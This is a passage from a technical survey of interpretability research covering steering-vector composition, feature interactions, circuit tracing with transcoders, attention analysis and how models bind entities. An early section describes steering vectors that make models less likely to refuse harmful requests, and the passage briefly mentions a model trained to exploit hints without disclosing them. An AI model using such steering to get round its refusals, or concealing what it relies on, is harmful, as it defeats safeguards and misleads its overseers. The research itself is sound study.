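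Steering vectors that change properties of a whole response may also interfere when added together. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) combined three of them in two Llama and two Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. One changed the language of the response, one made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and one made responses shorter. Each vector was a difference between mean activations, scaled to length 1.

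The researchers first tested each vector alone, at four layers and five strengths. Language worked best at an early layer, and refusal and conciseness worked best nearer the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they used layer 6 for language and layer 14 for the other two. At the latest layer tested, the language vector scored close to zero at every strength, so increasing the strength could not make up for a bad choice of layer. The best strengths ranged from 4 to 8 in the Llama family and from 40 to 80 in the Qwen family.

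They then added the vectors together, each at its own layer and strength. The score was the harmonic mean of success on each property and the relevance of the response. The language and refusal vectors combined well, and on average scored higher than written instructions in all four models. The language and conciseness vectors generally scored lower than written instructions and varied more between languages. All three vectors together scored higher than written instructions in every model, but with even more variation.

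Comparing combined directions with written instructions favours the combinations that include refusal. Models trained to refuse harmful requests often still refuse when instructed not to, so the written instruction is a weak baseline. Training doesn't create the same resistance to a request for a short answer in German.

Kang and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairs to the geometry of their vectors. The language and refusal vectors were nearly perpendicular at all depths, while the language and conciseness vectors had a slightly positive cosine in late layers. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding the refusal vector gave worse performance than language steering alone only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped most with the refusal vector in late layers. They call this evidence preliminary. A difficulty for this explanation is that the overlap appears in late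 layers, but they added the vectors in early and middle layers, where the cosines were close to zero.

Larger overlaps cause problems when vectors are added at the same layer. *ORBIT* (2026), which proposes rotating activations instead of adding to them, reports a cosine of 0.46 between vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone, and of −0.45 between concise and expert. By the formula for interference, adding the casual and empathetic vectors at strength 1 moves the activation 1.46 along each, which may be too much. Adding concise and expert at the same strength moves it only 0.55 along each. If the vectors have not been scaled to the same length, the longest can also dominate the sum.

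### Why other studies found that vectors interfere

Earlier attempts to add steering vectors went badly. van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, worked with five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, including short-sightedness and wealth-seeking. They merged the five vectors into one in eight different ways and added the result at a single layer. Only short-sightedness still changed substantially in the intended direction, and the anti-immigration vector generally had the reverse of its intended effect. Adding the vectors at five consecutive layers worked better. Short-sightedness and wealth-seeking then changed about as much as they did when steered alone, though two of the other behaviours were weaker and less stable. (The fifth, sycophancy about politics, had hardly responded even to its own vector.)

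Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, found that separate layers were not enough. They worked with vectors for writing styles in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Another model judged how strongly each style came through and how coherent the text was, both out of 100, and they treated coherence below 75 as a failure. The results for two styles at once were:

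| How they combined the vectors | Loss in style score against one vector (Qwen / Llama) | Coherence (Qwen / Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| Made perpendicular, then added | 29 / 16 | 37 / 56 |
| Added at different layers | 27 / 19 | 41 / 48 |
| Averaged at their tuned strengths | 30 / 20 | 48 / 65 |
| Scaled to equal length and averaged, layer 16 | 40 / 26 | 97 / 95 |
| Scaled to equal length and averaged, layer 20 | 20 / 23 | 76 / 88 |

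Every method weakened the styles. With four styles at once, most methods expressed them barely or not at all.

Kang and colleagues think earlier attempts failed because nobody had found the right layer and strength for each vector. This explanation fits van der Weij and colleagues' finding that results improved when they spread the vectors out, but not the results of Subbiah and colleagues, who tuned both layer and strength for every vector.

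Their tuning may be part of the problem. They chose the setting that expressed a style most strongly while keeping average coherence at 75 or above. Even a single vector makes text break down if it is strong enough, so tuning one close to that limit leaves little room to add a second. The table is consistent with this, since the two methods that kept the text coherent added a weaker combined vector.

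The properties also differ. A response can be in German and comply with a request without conflict, because one property concerns the language and the other concerns what the model is willing to do. Styles such as "short punchy sentences" and "parenthetical asides" both have to appear in the same sentences. The layers are also eight apart in the smaller Llama model that Kang and colleagues used, but between one and four apart in the work of Subbiah and colleagues.

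Finally, the studies define success differently. Kang and colleagues asked whether the combination beat written instructions, and Subbiah and colleagues asked whether each style was as strong in combination as it was alone. The same result could pass the first test and fail the second. None of the studies varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

### Do sums leave something out?

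Some researchers argue that addition is the wrong model even when it appears to work. *PolySAE* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks. Adding a "coffee" feature to a "star" feature may not capture its meaning. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) goes further by proposing that activations encode both which concepts are present and how they combine. For example, "surprise" means something different with "birthday" than with "diagnosis".

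Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 features on one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict the SAE's reconstruction error from the active features. The prediction had a linear part and a part built from products of pairs:

correction = Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ fᵢ fⱼ (vᵢ ∘ vⱼ)

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, wᵢ and vᵢ are vectors that the network learns, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A further step, omitted here, converts the second sum into an activation. Each product is zero unless both features are active, so the second sum can represent effects that appear only when features are active together.

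The correction reduced the reconstruction error by 23 per cent. When Claflin trained the SAE and the correction together, the error was 41 per cent lower than with an ordinary SAE.

Most of that improvement is not evidence for interactions. In the first version, the linear part supplied 95.5 per cent of the correction. A linear correction is still a sum of directions, so it mainly shows that the original dictionary could have been better. When Claflin ran the model on the reconstructions from the joint version, the linear part alone removed 50.9 per cent of the distortion in the model's predictions, and both parts together removed 51.9 per cent.

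More direct evidence comes from an experiment on formality and emotion. Claflin decomposed the output of the pairwise part into 7,500 further features and changed the strength of one of them. The effect on formal and casual words depended on whether the words were emotional, as it would if formality and emotion interacted (p = 0.027). But Claflin had picked this feature because it responded most strongly to the four combinations of formality and emotion, and a barely significant result is weak evidence when the feature was selected this way. Claflin also could not tell what these features meant, because the text that activated them most was largely punctuation marks and words like "that".

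The Starbucks example also has a simpler explanation. An earlier layer can detect that "coffee" and "star" occur together and write a new direction for the company into the residual stream, so the activation is still a sum. To refute additive storage, someone would have to show that extra dictionary entries cannot replace the product terms.

### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Even if activations are perfect sums, the effects of features on the output may not add up. To test whether they do, researchers can run the model four times, with both features, with each one alone and with neither. If g is the output they measure, the interaction is

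I = g(both) − g(first only) − g(second only) + g(neither)

Overlap alone does not produce an interaction. If two features at strength 1 have directions with a cosine of 0.2, a component that reads along the first direction gives 1.2 when both features are present, 1 for the first alone, 0.2 for the second alone and 0 for neither, so I = 0. The reading of 1.2 overstates the first feature's strength, but it is exactly the sum of the separate effects. Features with perpendicular directions can still interact. For two such features, again at strength 1, a neuron that adds the strengths, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero outputs 1 when both are present and 0 in the other three cases, so I = 1.

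Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested how well the effects of individual SAE features add up to their combined effect. For each prompt, they removed random subsets of the 16 most active features and let the model continue. They fitted a sum of individual effects to some of the subsets and used it to predict the results for others. The sum left some variation unexplained in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, but often very little. For choosing between singular and plural verbs in Mistral-7B, it typically left about 2 per cent unexplained. This rose to 12 per cent when they replaced the features with random combinations of them that spanned the same space. SAE features therefore come closer to having independent effects than arbitrary directions do.

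Steering produced much larger interactions. Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1-8B and measured the model's score on exam questions. Summing the directions' separate effects left 64 per cent of the variation in that score unexplained. Including interactions between pairs of directions reduced this to 39 per cent.

Interactions can also arise when one part of a model compensates for the loss of another. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes eleven attention heads in GPT-2 small that help it work out which of two people a sentence refers to. Some of them act as backups when the main ones are missing, so removing any single head does little damage. Removing all eleven together lowered the model's preference for the right name by 1.30, while the effects of removing each one separately add up to only 0.67. For eleven randomly chosen heads,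 the separate effects added up to roughly the combined effect.

This may be why making steering vectors perpendicular did not fix the style combinations that Subbiah and colleagues tested. Making the vectors perpendicular removes the overlap between them, but later layers can still respond differently to the pair than to either vector alone.

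## How features activate other features: tracing circuits

A neuron can turn a sum into a condition. Suppose the residual stream contains a "Texas" feature and a "capital" feature, each at strength 1 when present and 0 when absent. A neuron adds the two strengths, subtracts 1.5 and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function):

output = ReLU(Texas + capital − 1.5)

| Texas | Capital | Sum − 1.5 | Output |
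|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The neuron is active only when both features are present. If it then adds a vector for "Austin" to the residual stream, the model has derived a new feature from two old ones. If the 1.5 were 0.5, either feature alone would activate the neuron, and a negative weight on an input would let that input block the neuron. The output also depends on how strong each feature is, so "Texas" at strength 2 gives an output of 0.5 even if "capital" is absent.

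A single step of this kind cannot express every condition. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is supposed to detect that two numbers add up to 5. Its input before the threshold, f, is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Suppose a neuron is active when its input is positive, and it should detect pairs of numbers that add to 5. If each number adds its own amount to the input, the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the neuron is active on the first two, that total is positive, so the neuron is also wrongly active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Detecting the sum therefore takes intermediate features, which a later layer combines. Circuit tracing is a way to find such features and the connections between them for a given prompt.

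### Building a replacement for one prompt

The method extends the transcoder circuits that Dunefsky and Chlenski introduced in 2024. Ameisen and colleagues begin by training a cross-layer transcoder. If x_ℓ is the residual stream that the MLP at layer ℓ reads, the transcoder computes feature activations a_ℓ and a reconstruction ŷ_ℓ of that MLP's output:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

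JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The second line adds up what features at this layer and all earlier layers write to layer ℓ. In the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 features were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder takes about 210 hours on an H100 processor for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion.

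The transcoder then replaces all of the model's MLP layers. In a test on an 18-layer research model, the modified model predicted the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of cases. The test was harder than one on ordinary text, because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Still, errors at one layer change the inputs to the next, so they compound.

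To get closer to the original model, the researchers build a local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt only. At every layer and position, they add an error node, a fixed vector equal to the MLP's real output minus the reconstruction. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The attention patterns determine how much each position takes from each other position, and the model divides activations by the normalisation denominators to control their size.

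The local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly, but it would do so even with a bad transcoder, because the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder misses (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). The exact match is therefore not evidence that the features are the right ones.

### Edges, pruning and grouping

After this freezing, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold of each feature. The effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is then a simple product, which becomes an edge in the attribution graph:

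A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source on this prompt. The virtual weight w(s→t) measures how well what the source writes matches what the target reads:

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ (d_s,ℓ)ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

The vector d_s,ℓ is what the source writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction along which the target reads. The matrix J_ℓ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry information from the source to the target. If no attention head is involved, J_ℓ drops out and the weight is an ordinary dot product.

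The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold is applied. Suppose a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 2. The "Texas" feature is active at 3 with a weight of 0.4, so its edge is 1.2. Edges of 1.1 from "say a capital" and 0.3 from an error node bring the total to 2.6, so "say Austin" is active. Without "Texas", the total would be 1.4 and "say Austin" would be inactive.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge and rescale so that the edges into each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, so a path with edges of 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.2. If A is now the table of rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other through paths of any length is

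B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then prune the edges between them. This typically leaves 10 per cent of the nodes and 0.2 per cent of the edges. Because influence is calculated from absolute values, a feature that makes the model's answer less likely can rank as highly as one that makes it more likely.

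The last step before testing is to group similar features by hand into supernodes. For example, when the 18-layer model had to abbreviate "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, mattered for this task, so the researchers treated the three features as one.

### The Dallas circuit

Lindsey and colleagues found two routes to "Austin" for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the longer one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then raise the score of the word "Austin", both directly and by activating "say Austin" features. In the shorter route, "Dallas" features activate "say Austin" features directly, as one might expect if the model has often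 seen the two cities mentioned together.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked the graph against Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by making its activations negative. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

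Lindsey and colleagues then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded which features represented California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, this change should have made no difference, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Swapping in places that are not US states sometimes required stronger activations, and the researchers suggest that the features for those places fit less naturally into this circuit.

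The swap shows that the model can use a state to find a capital, but it doesn't measure how much the longer route and the shortcut each contributed to the original answer. The results also don't show whether "say Austin" strictly requires both inputs, like the neuron at the start of this section. Suppose "Texas" adds 2 to the scores of both "Austin" and "Houston", and "say a capital" adds 2 to "Austin" and "Sacramento". "Austin" then wins by 4 to 2 without a threshold, and removing either input changes the answer roughly as the researchers observed. Applying the four-run test for interactions to "say Austin" could distinguish the two explanations.

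### Connections that hold across prompts

An attribution graph covers one prompt, but the part of each virtual weight that runs through the residual stream without attention is the same on every prompt. This part is V = (sum of the vectors the source writes before the target's layer) · e_t. In principle, a table of these weights would be a wiring diagram of the whole replacement model.

In practice, interference makes most of the table hard to read, because even features that are never active together usually overlap a little. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature for naming games, many had no clear relation to games. They got a more sensible list by weighting each connection by how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

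V′ = V × (average of a_s a_t) / (average of a_t)

A drawback of this correction is that V′ is zero when a source reliably silences its target, however strong the connection, because the two are never active at the same time.

The uncorrected weights were much easier to interpret when the researchers looked only at features active on sums of two numbers below 100, where they could check each feature on all 10,000 problems. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses several routes in parallel. On one, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other routes estimate the rough size of the sum, with one feature active for sums near 92. Together the routes give 95. An intermediate step like the "6 + 9" feature is needed because a single threshold applied to the features for each number's last digit could not pick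 out all the sums ending in 5 and exclude the rest.

Suppressing the feature for the final 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for the final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. So the account is better at predicting which part of the answer changes than at predicting the new digit.

### Why attention heads look where they do

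An attention head computes how much each position should attend to each earlier one, then moves information accordingly. Freezing the attention patterns preserves this movement but doesn't explain how the head computed the patterns.

For some prompts, the attribution graph leaves out the interesting part of the computation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not why it chose that word to copy.

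Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is qᵀ W k, where q is the activation at the position that is looking (the query side), k is the activation at the position it might look at (the key side), and W is a fixed table of weights. They used SAEs to write both activations as sums of features, q = Σ aᵢuᵢ and k = Σ bⱼvⱼ. Multiplying out gives

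score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

Each term in the double sum is zero unless both features are present. Attention can therefore make one feature's effect depend on another without any threshold. A hundred active features on each side produce 10,000 terms, so the researchers sort them by size.

In the example, some heads first mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Their attention scores come mostly from a "first name" feature at "Sally" paired with a "title before a name" feature at "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the key side of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to do this in 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, but in fewer than half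 as many when they froze the attention patterns of the rest, which suggests that other heads otherwise compensate.

The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they clash. Pairing "banana" with "yellow" raises the attention score in the first kind of head and lowers it in the second, and "red" does the reverse. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

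In the original graphs, the features on "banana" looked similar in both cases, so the graphs could not explain the different answers. The difference came from which heads carried the information. Kamath and colleagues worked out each head's share of an edge using SAEs at every layer. They did not use transcoders because the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. However, using SAEs makes effects through MLP layers nonlinear, so an edge may apply only to the prompt being studied.

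The scores do not fully explain the attention pattern either. The softmax divides attention among positions according to their relative scores, so a high score matters only if the others are lower. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the score at every position but have no automatic way to find the important negative scores.

A similar approach works without a trained dictionary. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. Attention scores are high when features in the query and key align within these parts.

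### When the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these cover only a small part of what the model does. They are good evidence that certain mechanisms exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not of how common those mechanisms are.

Error nodes are one reason for the failures. They have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. In one test, the model refused a request for malware written with scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had led to the refusal. Their replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. On one sentence from a patent document, a graph built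 with a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61, and one with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.37.

The graphs also contain only active features. If the model's answer depends on a feature staying inactive, as in a circuit that can lead to false answers, the researcher has to guess which inactive feature to look for.

Grouping features by hand is another weakness. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The group they would label "say 'during'" is a collection of narrower features that changes from prompt to prompt. None of the automatic clustering methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce this manual work. However, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their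 labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions.

### Paths that exist only in the replacement

A transcoder can match every MLP output but compute it differently. Researchers intervene on the original model to check for this, but some interventions are almost certain to give the predicted result. If "Dallas" activates "Texas" and "Texas" activates "say Austin", inhibiting "Dallas" will almost certainly weaken "Texas", because the researchers calculate the edge and the effect from the same weights. Checking whether "say Austin" and the output also change is a more informative test.

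Ameisen and colleagues ran such tests on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in the graphs and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, though some of this agreement may come from direct effects that were bound to match. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the resulting activation shifts in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers, so long paths are less trustworthy than short ones.

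The transcoder's training can also make paths too short. Its sparsity penalty treats everything a feature writes as one long vector, so one early feature that writes to two layers can incur a smaller penalty than two features that write to one layer each (1.41 against 2, the same arithmetic that favours absorption). This can happen even if the model computes the second layer's output from the first's.

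*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows this in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The model computes a logical formula in steps, and the transcoder turns the multi-step circuit into a sum of one-step circuits with the same output. Ameisen and colleagues found something similar in a real language model. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version merged into features at the first layer. Merging makes the graph easier to read but hides how "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other from layer to layer. This bias gives more reason to doubt the shortcut in the Dallas graph than the route through Texas, which the swap supports.

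Per-layer transcoders do not solve the problem, because their replacement models diverge from the original about as much. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that transcoders reconstructed each MLP's output about as well as neuron-based alternatives did. But when used to replace the model as a whole, transcoders moved its predictions further from the original's than any neuron-based version did.

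However, optimising for the whole model may not improve the graphs. In a joint review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind describe one attempt. Further training of transcoders for GPT-2 reduced the divergence between the replacement's predictions and the original's from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got slightly worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

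### Replications and open tools

Other groups can now do this kind of tracing on open models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a library that finds, displays and tests circuits in models with up to 14 billion parameters. The project came out of an Anthropic fellowship, and two of its authors had worked on the original method. EleutherAI wrote a separate library, and Goodfire built its own version to study how GPT-2 handles "greater than" comparisons.

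According to the joint review, these replications reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally made sense, but they were missing pieces and contained parts that nobody could interpret. The behaviours were often simpler than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku because the models were smaller. By the time of the review, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a website that lets them do this without programming or hardware of their own.

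Training a transcoder is still the most demanding step, but researchers can often reuse an existing one. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used cross-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope 2 to look for anomalies in a small Gemma model they had trained to exploit hints without mentioning them. Researchers who need to train their own can use *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs.

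The replications also pointed to a limit that a better transcoder of the same kind may not remove. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a form of rotation, but attribution graphs for addition show lookup features for particular combinations of digits. The reviewers attribute this to training that rewards transcoders for preserving information but not the geometry. A graph can therefore trace how a model adds 57 and 39 without directly revealing its general method for addition. The reviewers suggest merging graphs from many related prompts, or training replacements that preserve the geometry.

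## Keeping track of which property belongs to which thing

After reading "The square is red. The circle is green", a language model should be able to say which shape is green. Adding features together cannot record this. The sum

red + square + green + circle

is the same for a red square and a green circle as for a green square and a red circle. This is the binding problem. A single feature for "red square" would solve it in this case, but a text can pair any name with any country, and a model cannot have a ready-made feature for every pair.

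A model partly solves this problem by keeping a separate activation at each token, so "red" and "green" do not have to share one sum. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, tested what happens without this separation, using sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", where two people and two verbs attach to one later word. Qwen3-32B barely beat chance at identifying who prepares or consumes what, and larger open models regularly made mistakes. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded even on the difficult version, but nobody has yet shown how they do it.

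A model needs more than separate positions to answer a later question. When asked for the colour of the circle, it can use attention to find the earlier word "circle", but the answer is at the word "green", so something has to link the two words.

### Labels shared by a pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model adds a matching label to both members of a pair. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. If k is the number of the pair, then

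activation at a name = f(name) + b(k)

activation at a country = g(country) + c(k)

The functions f and g give the vectors for the name and the country themselves, and b(k) and c(k) are binding vectors. To output the city where Bob lives, the model looks up the country whose binding vector has the same k as Bob's.

The researchers tested this on LLaMA 30B by exchanging the labels. They subtracted the average activation at the first country from the average at the second, over many texts. The countries themselves cancel out, which leaves c(2) − c(1). Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Accuracy, judged by the original text, was:

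| Binding vectors exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Those of the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Those of the names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The score compares only two answers, so confusing the model would have lowered accuracy to about 50 per cent. Accuracy near zero means that the model swapped the two answers. Exchanging both sets of vectors makes the labels match again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

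The labels also work across tasks to some extent. With three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with ones estimated from a task about coloured shapes. Accuracy was 71 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the task's own labels and 33 per cent for guessing. Labels from a biography task with longer answers gave only 47 per cent. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

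One label per pair isn't enough if each person has several properties. In a text that gives two people's birthplaces and current homes, the model has to track both the person and the relation. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) found that Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B arrange these in a grid, with the person's number along one direction and the relation's number along another. Shifting the relation's number made the model favour the answer for the next relation. Disturbing the grid lowered accuracy, while disturbances along random directions had little effect.

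Models can give the right answers without learning such labels. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB with arbitrary words. They then exchanged the average activations for the roles A and B and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. With a vocabulary of 500 words or more, it almost always did. With 100 words and two patterns, the networks solved new examples correctly, but the exchange changed the answer as expected only 5 per cent of the time. More varied training data also produced binding labels in a separate task that paired entities with attributes. The architecture mattered much less, and even networks without attention learned similar representations.

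### Looking back for the answer

A label is useful only if the model can find its match. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct does this in short stories about who believes what. In one such story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model proceeds roughly as follows:

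1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at "Carla" and "cup" contain labels for "second character" and "second object".
2. In layers 33 to 38, copies of both labels are present at "coffee", where they serve as an address. The same activation also contains a label for "second drink".
3. The question brings further copies of the character and object labels to the last token, where they serve as a pointer. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the label "second drink".
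4. Between layers 52 and 56, this label becomes a pointer itself. Attention follows it to the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. As in other attention computations, the match depends on features at both positions.

The best evidence for two separate retrievals comes from copying the last token's activation from another story into this one. In the other story, Carla comes first and her cup contains tea. Copying the activation after layer 56 makes the model answer "tea", because by then the model has already retrieved the word. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 makes the model answer "beer". That answer is wrong in both stories, but it is the expected answer if the activation contained only the label "first drink".

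When asked what Bob believes about the cup, the model should answer "unknown" unless the story also says that Bob can observe Carla. Prakash and colleagues found that the model gives this added sentence its own label, which later tokens use to retrieve information about Carla. Changing only the sentence's activations affects the answer up to layer 23, and changing only those of the question and answer tokens affects it after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changes only when both sets of activations are changed together, as we would expect if a pointer had to match an address.

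All these experiments used two-character stories that the model had already interpreted correctly. They show how the mechanism works when it succeeds, but not how well it works with a long list.

### Three ways to retrieve the paired word

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer. The positional mechanism uses the group's place in the list, the lexical mechanism uses the word in the question to find the word paired with it, and the reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself.

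Usually all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers copied the last token's activation from one prompt into another, just before the model retrieved the answer. A made-up example with three people shows the idea:

- First prompt: Ann has the book, Ben has the coin, Cara has the key. What does Dan have?
- Second prompt: Cara has the book, Ann has the key, Ben has the coin. What does Ann have?

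The right answers are "unknown" and "key". If a researcher copies the activation from the second prompt into the first, each mechanism makes a different error:

| Mechanism | What the copied activation specifies | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | coin |
| Lexical | the object paired with Ann | book |
| Reflexive | the word "key" | key |

The reflexive mechanism matters when the question is "Who has the key?" Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at "Ann" cannot contain anything about the key, which comes later. The lexical mechanism therefore cannot find "Ann" by matching on the key, and the model needs a pointer to "Ann" instead.

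Such a pointer is hard to distinguish from the answer itself. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied activations into prompts that did not contain the answer word. The model did not produce the word, as expected if the activations held a pointer, which would have nothing to point to in the new prompt. When they made the copy one layer later, after retrieval, the model produced the word.

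In Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone at the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers. Many of the others were words from nearby groups, so the typical positional error is to name a neighbour's object. The researchers described the score of the answer word in group i as

score(i) = w × N(i; p, σ²) + (lexical weight if i = l) + (reflexive weight if i = r)

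Here p, l and r are the groups that the three mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ is greatest when p is a group in the middle. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each favour exactly one group.

They fitted the weights to some of the interventions and predicted the model's probabilities in others. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the combined formula scored 0.95 on average. A formula that used only position, and treated it as exact, scored 0.44, which is worse than assigning every group the same probability (0.50). These scores measure how well each formula predicts the model's behaviour, including the model's mistakes, not how often the model was right.

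Adding irrelevant sentences between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism and made the positional one less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may be why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

### How many pairs a model can recall

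Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models lists of nouns paired with action words and asked for one pair. They defined capacity as the list length at which accuracy falls below the midpoint between chance and the model's accuracy on a single pair. Across 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, capacity ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the most the test could measure.

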